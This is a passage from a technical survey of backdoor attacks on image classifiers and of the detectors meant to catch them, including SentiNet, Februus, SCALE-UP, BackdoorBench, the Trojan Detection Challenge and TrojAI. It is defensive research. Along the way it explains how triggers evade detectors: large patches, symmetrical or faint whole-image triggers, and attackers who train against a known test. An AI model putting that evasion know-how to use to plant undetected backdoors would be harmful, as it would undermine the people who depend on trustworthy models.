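SentiNet then pastes the region onto 100 clean test images and counts how many change to the suspicious class. A stamp should change most of them, while a small piece of an ordinary object should change few. A large piece could change many simply by hiding what is underneath, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in the same shape. If the model remains confident with the noise in place, the region was not hiding anything important. A picture is suspicious if its region changes many predictions and noise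 of the same shape barely lowers the model's confidence. Chou and colleagues set the threshold by fitting a curve to the results for clean pictures, so they need no examples of the attack.

The Purdue group's square stamp worked on 368 of 400 faces. SentiNet caught 365 of those and raised one false alarm among 400 clean faces. SentiNet did much worse on a traffic-sign detector from the original BadNets study, where the trigger was a yellow flower. The flower worked on 134 of 145 stop signs, and SentiNet caught 114 of those, or 85%. It also flagged 19 of the 145 clean signs, or 13%.

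Chou and colleagues blame the traffic-sign network's coarser grid of responses, which made the region include parts of the picture unrelated to the flower. A second reason may be that Gu and colleagues trained that network to react to the flower on stop signs, whereas SentiNet pastes it onto signs of every class.

SentiNet also detects adversarial patches, which attackers optimise against models without a backdoor. It caught 98.5% of the successful patches on an ordinary ImageNet model. An alarm is therefore evidence of an attack, but not necessarily of a backdoor.

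### Cutting the region out and repainting it

Rejecting a picture is not always an option, since a car that sees a suspicious stop sign still has to decide whether to brake. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore removes the suspicious region before classifying the picture. It finds the region with Grad-CAM, covers it with a grey box, and uses a second network to paint in what was probably there. Without this last step, the removal can lower accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

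The second network is a generative adversarial network. A generator fills in the missing region, while two other networks learn to tell the result from real photographs, one using the whole picture and one using only the repaired region. It trains on unlabelled photographs with random holes, so the defender does not need to know where the stamp will be, but she does need some labelled pictures to decide how much of an image to remove. Doan and colleagues removed as much as they could while keeping the loss of accuracy on clean pictures below 2%.

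The results, in percent, were:

| Task | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on stamped pictures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.25 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 0.00 | 96.8 | 95.1 | 96.6 |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100 | 0.12 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 97.0 |
| Faces | 100 | 0.00 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 91.8 |

On traffic signs, Februus did more harm to clean pictures than to stamped ones, probably because it always removes whatever matters most to the prediction. Removing the sticker from a stamped sign helps the model, but when there is no sticker, Februus removes part of the sign itself.

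Februus works better against source-specific triggers than a method that tests the stamp on other pictures, because it only has to find the region that drives the prediction for the image being checked. In a face model where the stamp worked on 50 of 170 people, Februus reduced the ASR from 98.0% to 15.2%, which is still far from the results in the table.

Both methods assume that the trigger is compact. In SentiNet's test, a very large patch hides most of the object, but so does noise of the same shape, so the patch looks like an ordinary large object. Chou and colleagues found that adversarial patches covering more than about 35% of the picture could escape detection and still work 90% of the time. Februus still blocked a Post-it note that covered 25% of a traffic sign image, holding the attack's success rate to 1.9%. But the repainted pictures were harder to recognise. Accuracy began to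 fall once the note covered more than 14% of the image, and was down to 80.6% at 25%. A trigger in two separate pieces did not cause this problem, and its success rate after repair was 0.3%. A faint pattern across the whole picture would leave no distinct region to cut out.

### Mirroring or shrinking every picture

A much cheaper defence is to transform every picture in the same way before classifying it. Li and colleagues proposed this after finding that a fixed stamp stops working when it moves by a few pixels. Mirroring sends a stamp from the bottom right corner to the bottom left. Shrinking and padding the picture changes the stamp's size as well as its position. They compared these with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the picture. For a black and white 3-by-3 square on CIFAR-10, the results in percent were:

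| Transformation | ASR, VGG-19 | Clean accuracy, VGG-19 | ASR, ResNet-34 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 91.9 | 100 | 94.1 |
| Mirroring | 1.1 | 91.0 | 0.8 | 93.6 |
| Shrinking by 4 pixels | 1.6 | 87.6 | 1.5 | 91.4 |
| Auto-encoder | 2.1 | 86.4 | 2.7 | 87.5 |

Mirroring lowers the attack success rate to about 1% and reduces clean accuracy by less than one point, as long as the stamp is where the defender expects it to be. It requires no clean pictures, no access to the model and no extra passes through it.

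Mirroring does not work against a symmetrical trigger. The label-consistent attack by Turner and colleagues uses one, and it still worked 95.7% of the time on VGG-19 after mirroring. Shrinking reduced that to 3.7%. A plain square in the middle of the picture would also survive mirroring. Mirroring also causes problems with traffic signs because it changes "turn left" into "turn right".

Changing the colours or adding noise is no substitute for moving the stamp, because these changes leave it in place. An attacker who varies the stamp's placement in training defeats both transformations that move it, unless the defender shrinks the picture further than the attacker anticipated. Shrinking by even four pixels lowers accuracy by 2.7 to 4.3 points.

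### Multiplying the pixel values

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply all the pixel values in a picture and check whether the label stays the same. They use the factors 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and cap every value at the maximum. The score is

SPC = (number of multiplied copies that keep the original label) / (number of copies)

SPC stands for scaled prediction consistency. A stamped picture whose five copies are all classified as the target scores 1, and a clean picture that keeps its label in two copies scores 0.4. The defender flags any picture that scores above a threshold. SCALE-UP needs only the predicted labels, whereas STRIP needs the probabilities, so SCALE-UP also works on an online service that returns only a label. Five copies allow only six possible scores, so the defender has little room to fine-tune the threshold.

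A factor of 5 turns a dark blue pixel of (20, 40, 60) into (100, 200, 255) and makes most of the photograph pale. Stamps hold up well because white pixels are already at 255 and black ones stay at 0, so a stamp made only of black and white pixels does not change. The grey in the stamp that Li and colleagues used would turn white, but their backdoor worked just as well with lighter greys. A plain white square is more vulnerable because it can disappear into a background that has also turned white.

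Guo and colleagues also give a proof that a stamped picture keeps the target label at any scale. The proof replaces the network with a much simpler classifier and applies as the number of stamped training images approaches the number of clean ones. Most attackers stamp far fewer images, so the experiments are better evidence.

They compared the methods by AUC, this time for telling stamped pictures from clean ones (guessing gives 0.5). All the models were ResNets:

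| Dataset and attack | STRIP | Shrinking | SCALE-UP, no clean pictures | SCALE-UP, 100 clean pictures per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | 0.989 | 0.951 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| TinyImageNet, BadNets patch | 0.959 | 0.871 | 0.936 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10, patch with varied placement | 0.971 | 0.631 | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 0.475 | 0.531 | 0.918 | 0.925 |

The clean pictures in the last column correct for some classes keeping their label under scaling more often than others. This correction helped a little for TinyImageNet and made no difference for the CIFAR-10 patch.

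STRIP detected ordinary patches slightly better than SCALE-UP on both datasets. SCALE-UP did better on triggers such as WaNet's slight warping, which STRIP could not detect at all. Shrinking did poorly against patches with varied placement, as expected from Li and colleagues' experiments. Patch size mattered little for SCALE-UP, whose AUC stayed above 0.93 for every size on TinyImageNet.

A weaker backdoor is harder to detect, but mainly on the pictures where it fails. When Guo and colleagues stamped only 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the attack worked less than 70% of the time. The detection AUC was above 0.8 for all stamped pictures and above 0.95 for those the model assigned to the target class. Gao and colleagues similarly found that most of the stamped pictures that passed STRIP's check were no longer classified as the target, so they were harmless. A false acceptance rate that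 counts every stamped picture therefore overstates the danger.

### Multiplying the model's parameters

Multiplying pixel values by larger factors changes very little once most of them have reached their maximum. The signals inside the network have no such limit, so *IBD-PSC* (2024) amplifies the parameters of some batch-normalisation layers instead. The defender then checks how confident the amplified versions of the model are in the original label. This confidence varies much less between versions for stamped pictures than for clean ones.

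The number of layers to amplify depends on the network, so the method includes a procedure for choosing it. The paper tests the method on thirteen attacks and gives a theoretical argument for the effect. The defender must be able to change the weights, so customers of an online service cannot use this method, though they can use SCALE-UP. The method also requires batch-normalisation layers, which the standard vision transformer does not have.

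### What the checks need and cost

| Method | Access to the model | Clean pictures | Extra time per picture | Cost for clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Class probabilities | A held-out set | 6.1 ms with 10 mixtures | Rejects a chosen share, such as 1% |
| SentiNet | Internal responses and gradients | 100 for testing | 2.5 s | Rejected 0.3% of faces and 13% of traffic signs |
| Februus | Internal responses and gradients | Many unlabelled, some labelled | 6 to 30 ms | 0.1 to 1.7 points of accuracy |
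| Mirroring | None | None | Almost none | 0.5 to 0.9 points of accuracy |
| Shrinking by 4 pixels | None | None | Almost none | 2.7 to 4.3 points of accuracy |
| SCALE-UP | Labels | None, or 100 per class | About 5% | Depends on the threshold |

The times come from different computers and networks, so only large differences mean much. STRIP adds 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that takes 4.6, more than doubling the total. SCALE-UP also needs five extra passes, but Guo and colleagues run all the copies at once, which avoids most of the extra time. SentiNet is too slow for driving, at 2.5 seconds per picture by its designers' estimate and 23.3 seconds on a face task according to Doan and colleagues.

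When attacks are rare, methods that raise an alarm can produce far more false alarms than real ones, even with a low false rejection rate. If 100 of a million pictures carry a stamp, a check that rejects 1% of clean pictures produces about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 real ones. That may be too many if a person has to look at each alarm. Februus, mirroring and shrinking avoid this problem because they always return an answer, but they don't warn the defender that someone is attacking the model.

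An attacker who controls training and knows which test the defender will use can train the model to make that test less effective. In the 2026 TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues write that no single safeguard is enough. They recommend both filtering inputs while the model is in use and checking where the data and the model came from.

### Vision transformers

Most of these results come from convolutional networks, and some of the methods carry over to transformers more easily than others. STRIP uses only the output probabilities and SCALE-UP only the labels, so a defender can apply both to any classifier. But Liu and colleagues, who designed the PASTA trigger for transformers in 2026, call STRIP a defence specific to convolutional networks. They report that the entropies of clean pictures and pictures with their trigger largely overlapped, so STRIP could not separate them.

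PASTA attributes STRIP's poor result to the design of the trigger, which changes the pixels only slightly and attracts little unusual attention inside the network. This explanation doesn't depend on the model being a transformer. STRIP did no better than guessing on an ordinary ResNet against WaNet, whose changes are also faint. The PASTA result is therefore weak evidence about how STRIP would do against an opaque white square on a transformer.

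Mirroring may be less reliable on transformers. It would probably stop an ordinary BadNets stamp, which Liu and colleagues found rarely works outside its original patch. But the BadViT stamp works in every patch, so it would probably still work after mirroring if reversing the pattern doesn't disable it.

Newer detectors use the structure of the transformer. Each self-attention layer has several heads, which separately calculate how much each part of the picture should contribute. *DetectViT* (2026) looks for discrepancies between these heads as the model processes a picture. Like SentiNet and Februus, it requires access to the inside of the model.

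Pretrained vision encoders output features rather than labels or class probabilities, so STRIP and SCALE-UP cannot be used on them until someone adds a classifier. *BackdoorIDS* detects triggered inputs to these encoders without training on examples of the attack.

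## Patch triggers as the standard test in benchmarks and competitions

Researchers need many backdoored models with known triggers to compare defences fairly, so several groups have built shared collections. Some groups run many attacks against many defences and publish the scores. Others release trained networks, only some of them backdoored, and invite contestants to write programs that find the backdoors. Nearly all of these collections include a patch trigger, though it is not always the white corner square.

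### How the collections specify their patches

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide code for 20 attacks and 32 defences. They tested 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and TinyImageNet. They used four networks, one of them a vision transformer, and five poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. They report 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations.

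Wu and colleagues' *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (2022) describes the benchmark's BadNets patch as a pure white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner, with no margin. Every stamped image gets the label of class 0. On a 32-pixel image, the square spans 9.4% of the width and covers 0.9% of the area. Wu and colleagues enlarged it for TinyImageNet, where the attack success rate (ASR) recovered after dropping on CIFAR-100 and the traffic signs. Comparing datasets in BackdoorBench therefore partly means comparing patch sizes.

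An earlier platform, *TrojanZoo* (2020), also aimed to test attacks and defences in one framework. According to Wu and colleagues, it has eight attacks and 14 defences, and some of its experiments vary the size and transparency of the trigger.

Universal Litmus Patterns, also from 2020, is a detection method that learns from networks labelled as clean or backdoored. It optimises a few input images, runs them through each network, and trains a simple classifier on the outputs. Such methods created a demand for large sets of labelled networks.

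The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, supplied thousands of patch triggers. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe patches filled with random pixels, each either fully on or fully off. Every patch has its own size and position, so contestants could not just look for a white patch in the corner. The paper does not report the range of sizes or the poison rates.

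| Collection | Images | Patch | Label rule | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs, TinyImageNet | White square, bottom right | All-to-one, class 0 | ASR, clean accuracy, combined scores |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs | Rectangle of random pixels, varying size and place | All-to-one, random target | ROC-AUC, accuracy, mask overlap |
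| TrojAI image rounds | Artificial signs on street scenes | Coloured polygons | Mostly chosen source classes | Cross-entropy, ROC-AUC |

### BadNets against other triggers in BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench combines the effect of a defence on the backdoor and on ordinary images in one number, the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

A defence that reduces the ASR from 95% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy by two points has a DER of (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.94. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. If the attack originally worked only 40% of the time, even a perfect repair scores just 0.70, so a low DER can result from a weak attack as well as a weak defence. TrojAI's repair rounds avoid this problem by dividing the fall in ASR by the original ASR, which gives the same perfect repair a score of 1.

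With a PreAct-ResNet18, a convolutional network, and 5% of the images poisoned, most defences had a high DER against BadNets, which uses a small white square as its trigger. Most had a low DER on all four datasets against Blended, which lays a faint Hello Kitty cartoon over the whole picture. Wu and colleagues conclude that the white square is easy to remove and that Blended is still a strong test, although it dates from 2017. Both triggers are the same in every image, so the square is probably easier to remove because it is small and opaque, not because it never changes.

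The ranking of defences also depends on the poison rate. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the images that a network learns fastest. Of the 500 CIFAR-10 images it isolated after the label-consistent attack, none were poisoned at a 5% poison rate and all were at 10%. Fine-tuning on clean images also removed this backdoor much better at 10%. Wu and colleagues explain that the network fitted clean images less well at that rate, classifying 92% of the fine-tuning images correctly instead of 99%, so fine-tuning changed its weights more.

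The drop to 92% may have a simpler explanation. The label-consistent attack can only alter images of the target class, and each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the training set, so a 10% poisoning rate alters every image in the target class. The network would then train on no clean images of that class and would probably misclassify many of them. A 10% rate is therefore an unusual setting for clean-label attacks, although it is ordinary for BadNets.

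With most triggers, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones, but with BadNets' white square it sometimes fell more slowly. Wu and colleagues suspect that the patch is too small to withstand the random changes that augmentation makes to training images. This would explain the difference from the 2021 experiments on Anti-Backdoor Learning, where images were isolated without augmentation and BadNets was among the fastest attacks to learn.

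Augmentation may also have changed where the patch works. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a patch in one top corner also responded to it in the other top corner, but not in the bottom ones. Random mirroring in training would have this effect, but it cannot be the full explanation because the pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100.

Single runs are another source of error. When Wu and colleagues repeated their 2022 tests with five random seeds, most results hardly changed, but Neural Cleanse's varied a lot. Neural Cleanse removed the backdoor if its search detected it, and otherwise left it nearly intact.

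### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In 2026, Karayalçin and colleagues cited the BackdoorBench leaderboard as evidence that defences which work well on convolutional networks do much worse on vision transformers. This is partly because three of the pruning methods in BackdoorBench use information from batch-normalisation layers, which standard vision transformers do not have.

Weak attacks complicate the comparison. Some of the published transformers trained with a 1% poison rate had an ASR of only 40% to 70%, and the LF attack, which uses a smooth pattern, never reached 5%. As the 40% example shows, no defence can get a high DER against such models. A comparison of the two designs should therefore include the ASR before and after the defence as well as the combined score.

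Two defences designed for transformers look for parts of the picture that receive unusual attention inside the network. According to Karayalçin and colleagues, they work well only against patch triggers. A benchmark that used only BadNets would make them look far better than they are.

### Hidden backdoors in the Trojan Detection Challenge

Mazeika and colleagues made their backdoors hard to find. They continued training clean networks on stamped images, penalised them for becoming too different from clean ones, and trained them to ignore incorrect triggers. In the main detection task, half the triggers were patches and half were random patterns blended over the whole image. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST, larger residual networks for the two CIFAR datasets, and vision transformers for traffic signs.

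Contestants received 1,000 labelled networks to learn from, and had to classify another set. The score was the AUC, here called ROC-AUC, on which guessing scores 50%. Two other tasks used only backdoored networks. In one, contestants had to name the target class, and in the other they had to predict which pixels the patch covered. The score for the second was

IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask)

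IoU stands for intersection over union, and it penalizes small position errors heavily. If the real patch is a 4-by-4 square and the predicted patch is the same size but two pixels too far left, the masks share 8 of the 24 pixels they cover together, for a score of 33%.

| Task | Neural Cleanse (%) | Best entry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the backdoor (ROC-AUC) | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Name the target class (accuracy) | 55.7 | 98.6 |
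| Locate the patch (IoU) | 6.6 | 28.4 |
| Detect backdoors from the final round (ROC-AUC) | 60.3 | 100 |

For the final round, the organisers built 1,000 new MNIST networks with a method that one of the teams had designed to evade detection. Neural Cleanse did worse than before, and two other standard detectors did no better than guessing. The best entries still separated the backdoored networks from the clean ones perfectly, so an attack that evades existing detectors may still be caught by a new one.

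For most of the networks, the team that won the main task computed summary statistics of each layer's weights and trained simple regression models on them, without searching for a trigger. The near-perfect scores call for some caution, because the backdoored networks had gone through a second stage of training. If the clean ones had not, a detector could succeed by recognising signs of the extra training. Clean networks that had gone through the same second stage without a trigger would be a useful control.

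### TrojAI's traffic signs, round by round

TrojAI's contest lasted longer and had more varied triggers. Reese and colleagues list 6,479 models for its five image-classification rounds, which ran from June 2020 to September 2022. Across the whole programme, about half the models had backdoors.

The triggers gradually became more difficult. Besides the coloured polygons, TrojAI used "Instagram triggers", filters that change the colours of the whole picture, for example to sepia. Reese and colleagues write that these filters challenge detectors that assume a compact trigger. By February 2021 (round 4), a backdoored model could have two triggers, and some triggers worked only in a certain place or colour. In September 2022 (round 11), a model could have up to four triggers, and some filters covered only part of the picture.

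TrojAI also changed its models. It trained its early image models from scratch, each from a different random starting point, and later added backdoors to pretrained networks. Round 11 included two convolutional networks, MobileNet v2 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists 288 training models for this round, half of them backdoored, while the earlier rounds had at least 1,000 each.

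TrojAI's trainers used adversarial training to stop natural vulnerabilities from looking like planted triggers. They also required high accuracy, because a badly trained network can consistently confuse two classes without any trigger.

Contestants never saw the test models. They submitted their programs to NIST, which ran them on isolated machines without an internet connection. This kept contestants from examining the models by hand and tested whether the programs could run without their help.

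### Cross-entropy and ROC-AUC

For each model, a TrojAI detector outputs a probability p that the model has a backdoor. The early rounds scored it by cross-entropy:

loss = −ln(p) for a backdoored model, and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one

Always answering 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.69. To beat an early round, a detector had to halve this, to about 0.345. The best scores were:

| Round | Training models | Test models | Best detector | All teams' best detectors combined |
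|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | 1,000 | 100 | 0.303 | 0.260 |
| 2 (August 2020) | 1,104 | 144 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| 3 (December 2020) | 1,008 | 288 | 0.300 | 0.204 |
| 4 (February 2021) | 1,007 | 288 | 0.322 | 0.228 |

The best detector narrowly beat the target loss of 0.3 each time, but lower losses may have been possible. Reese and colleagues found that teams tended to switch to more experimental methods once they had beaten a round, so they had little reason to keep improving the method that worked. Combining the teams' detectors lowered the loss considerably in rounds 3 and 4, which suggests that the detectors failed on different models.

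Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Assigning a clean model a 0.999 probability of having a backdoor gives a loss of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.9, so a team can improve its score by making its detector less confident. In round 11, one team lowered its loss from 0.35 to 0.26 mainly in this way. Its ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the models are ranked, barely rose, from 0.959 to 0.966.

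An extreme case comes from a later round on classifiers for PDF files, where one team allowed its detector only two answers, 0 and 0.92. This gave the lowest loss of the round, 0.147, and a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Both numbers are what one would get if the detector had found all 60 backdoors in a test set of 120 models and wrongly flagged five of the 60 clean ones:

(60 × 0.083 + 5 × 2.53) / 120 = 0.147

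Another of the team's detectors ranked the models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992, but had a loss of 0.244. TrojAI later made ROC-AUC its main measure.

### How well detectors carry over to new models

NIST ran the detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds. Most did well only on the round their team had built them for. One team's round 3 detectors did well on that round but poorly on the other two, and none of the round 3 detectors did well on round 4. The exception to this pattern was a team from Purdue and Rutgers, whose detectors became more general over time. Some of its round 4 entries also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

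All three rounds used the same kind of image, so they are a fairly mild test of whether a detector works elsewhere. A score from a single round is weak evidence of how the detector would do on a model from an unknown source.

Reese and colleagues compared results on the published training models with results on the hidden ones. In round 4, the Purdue–Rutgers team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones, which is a clear sign of overfitting. The team's next entry did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and beat the round. Teams did about as well on a further set that NIST had held back, so there was no sign that they had learned the test set by submitting repeatedly.

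### Which models are hard to classify

To find out what makes a model difficult, NIST trained a decision tree for each good detector. The tree predicts from the properties of a model, such as its number of classes, whether the detector will classify it correctly. The results for rounds 4 and 11 often disagree:

| Property | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | Less accurate models were harder | More accurate models were harder |
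| Number of classes | Few were harder for one team, many for another | Fewer than 15 were harder (76% correct against 87%) |
| Number of triggers | One was harder than two | Little effect |
| Network design | Little effect | Large effect for some teams |

Some of these differences could be due to chance in sampling, because the settings in round 4 allow about 900 million different models and NIST could analyse only about 300. Reese and colleagues trust the round 11 results more because that set was better balanced. The share of training images with the trigger changed detection accuracy in round 4 by 8.4 points on average, but the report contradicts itself on whether high or low shares make detection harder.

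The report also suggests that newer designs such as the vision transformer are harder to check than ResNet-50. The numbers support this only in part. For the three teams whose results varied most, the share of models that their detectors classified correctly was:

| Team | MobileNet v2 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) | Vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI-2 | 76.5 | 87.8 | 83.1 |
| Perspecta-IUB | 67.2 | 95.1 | 77.4 |
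| TrinitySRITrojAI | 83.8 | 83.3 | 75.7 |

For two of the teams, MobileNet was harder than the transformer, although it is the older design.

In round 4, backdoored models with a medium number of adversarial training steps were slightly easier to detect than those with the lowest or highest number. In round 11, the corresponding setting made almost no difference.

A backdoor detector also has settings of its own, which NIST tested on object-detection models and PDF classifiers but not on the traffic-sign classifiers. For one of the leading detectors, NIST tried 128 values of a setting on 119 object-detection models, retraining the detector each time. Of the 15,232 answers, 10% were wrong when NIST varied the learning rate, compared with 6% when it varied the number of decision trees. The values that led to wrong answers largely overlapped with those that led to right ones, so there was no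 obviously safe range.

### Weight analysis or trigger inversion?

The TrojAI teams mainly used trigger inversion and weight analysis, which checks a model's parameters for statistical irregularities without running any images through it. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when similar reference models are available. It is much less effective on large models, which helps explain why they rate inversion higher despite the computation it requires.

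The Trojan Detection Challenge seems to be a counterexample, since a method based on weight statistics won its main task. But its conditions were close to ideal for weight analysis, with fairly small networks and 1,000 labelled examples. TrojAI's switch to pretrained networks probably helped weight analysis too. Adding a backdoor to a pretrained network changes its weights only slightly, so a detector can compare them with those of other networks that started from the same weights.

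The contest results overstate what weight analysis can do for someone who downloads a single model from a stranger, because that person rarely has hundreds of similar models, labelled as clean or backdoored, to compare it with.

### Does a common patch reward the wrong defences?

The main argument for a standard patch is that it takes little computation and leaves little room for error. The white square in BackdoorBench has only a colour, a size and a position, while an attacker using SSBA must first train a separate network for 140,000 steps to create the faint patterns. Computing time adds up in a large collection. Reese and colleagues put the training time for a simple image model at 5 to 10 hours on one A100 graphics card, so the 6,479 models of the image rounds would take roughly 32,000 to 65,000 hours on one card.

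A patch also has a known outline, so organisers can measure whether a detector found the right pixels. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants who could name the target class almost every time still located the patch only roughly, with a best IoU of 28%. An equivalent test would be much harder to define for a trigger that warps the whole image.

Comparability is a weaker reason for using patch triggers as the standard test than it seems, because papers use different marks under the name "BadNets". The differences matter, since Wu and colleagues found that a larger square makes the attack stronger but also easier for defences to find. They kept most settings fixed for all tests. Where a method's settings had not been published, they chose values that reproduced the original results. If those results came from a small patch, the benchmark uses settings that suit small patches.

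Critics of the patch as a default argue that it favours defences built around small, fixed marks, and the results for some methods clearly support this. K-Arm classified every model correctly when the trigger was a patch, but did no better than guessing when it was a colour filter. STRIP would also look nearly perfect if tested only on BadNets, but it did no better than guessing against slight warping.

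But patches do not make the test easier for every defence. Karayalçin and colleagues' weight-based detector for vision transformers worked on two subtle whole-image attacks but not on patches. A benchmark without patches would not have revealed this weakness.

TrojAI's round 11 is the best evidence that detectors are not always better at detecting patches. Accuracy on backdoored models was more than 20% lower when none of their triggers was a colour filter. Polygons were therefore harder to detect than filters, the opposite of K-Arm's results. Contestants knew that filters would occur and could build their detectors accordingly, so which detectors do well on a benchmark seems to depend on the triggers it includes.

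The Trojan Detection Challenge allows a similar check. A detector that recognised every patch but could only guess at blended triggers would have a ROC-AUC of

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

The winners could therefore have scored 99.98% only by detecting both kinds of trigger almost perfectly. Neural Cleanse, which scored 73.7%, could have been excellent on patches and useless on blended triggers, or mediocre on both. Mazeika and colleagues report only the combined score, so readers cannot tell which. Separate scores for each kind of trigger would settle such questions without training more models.
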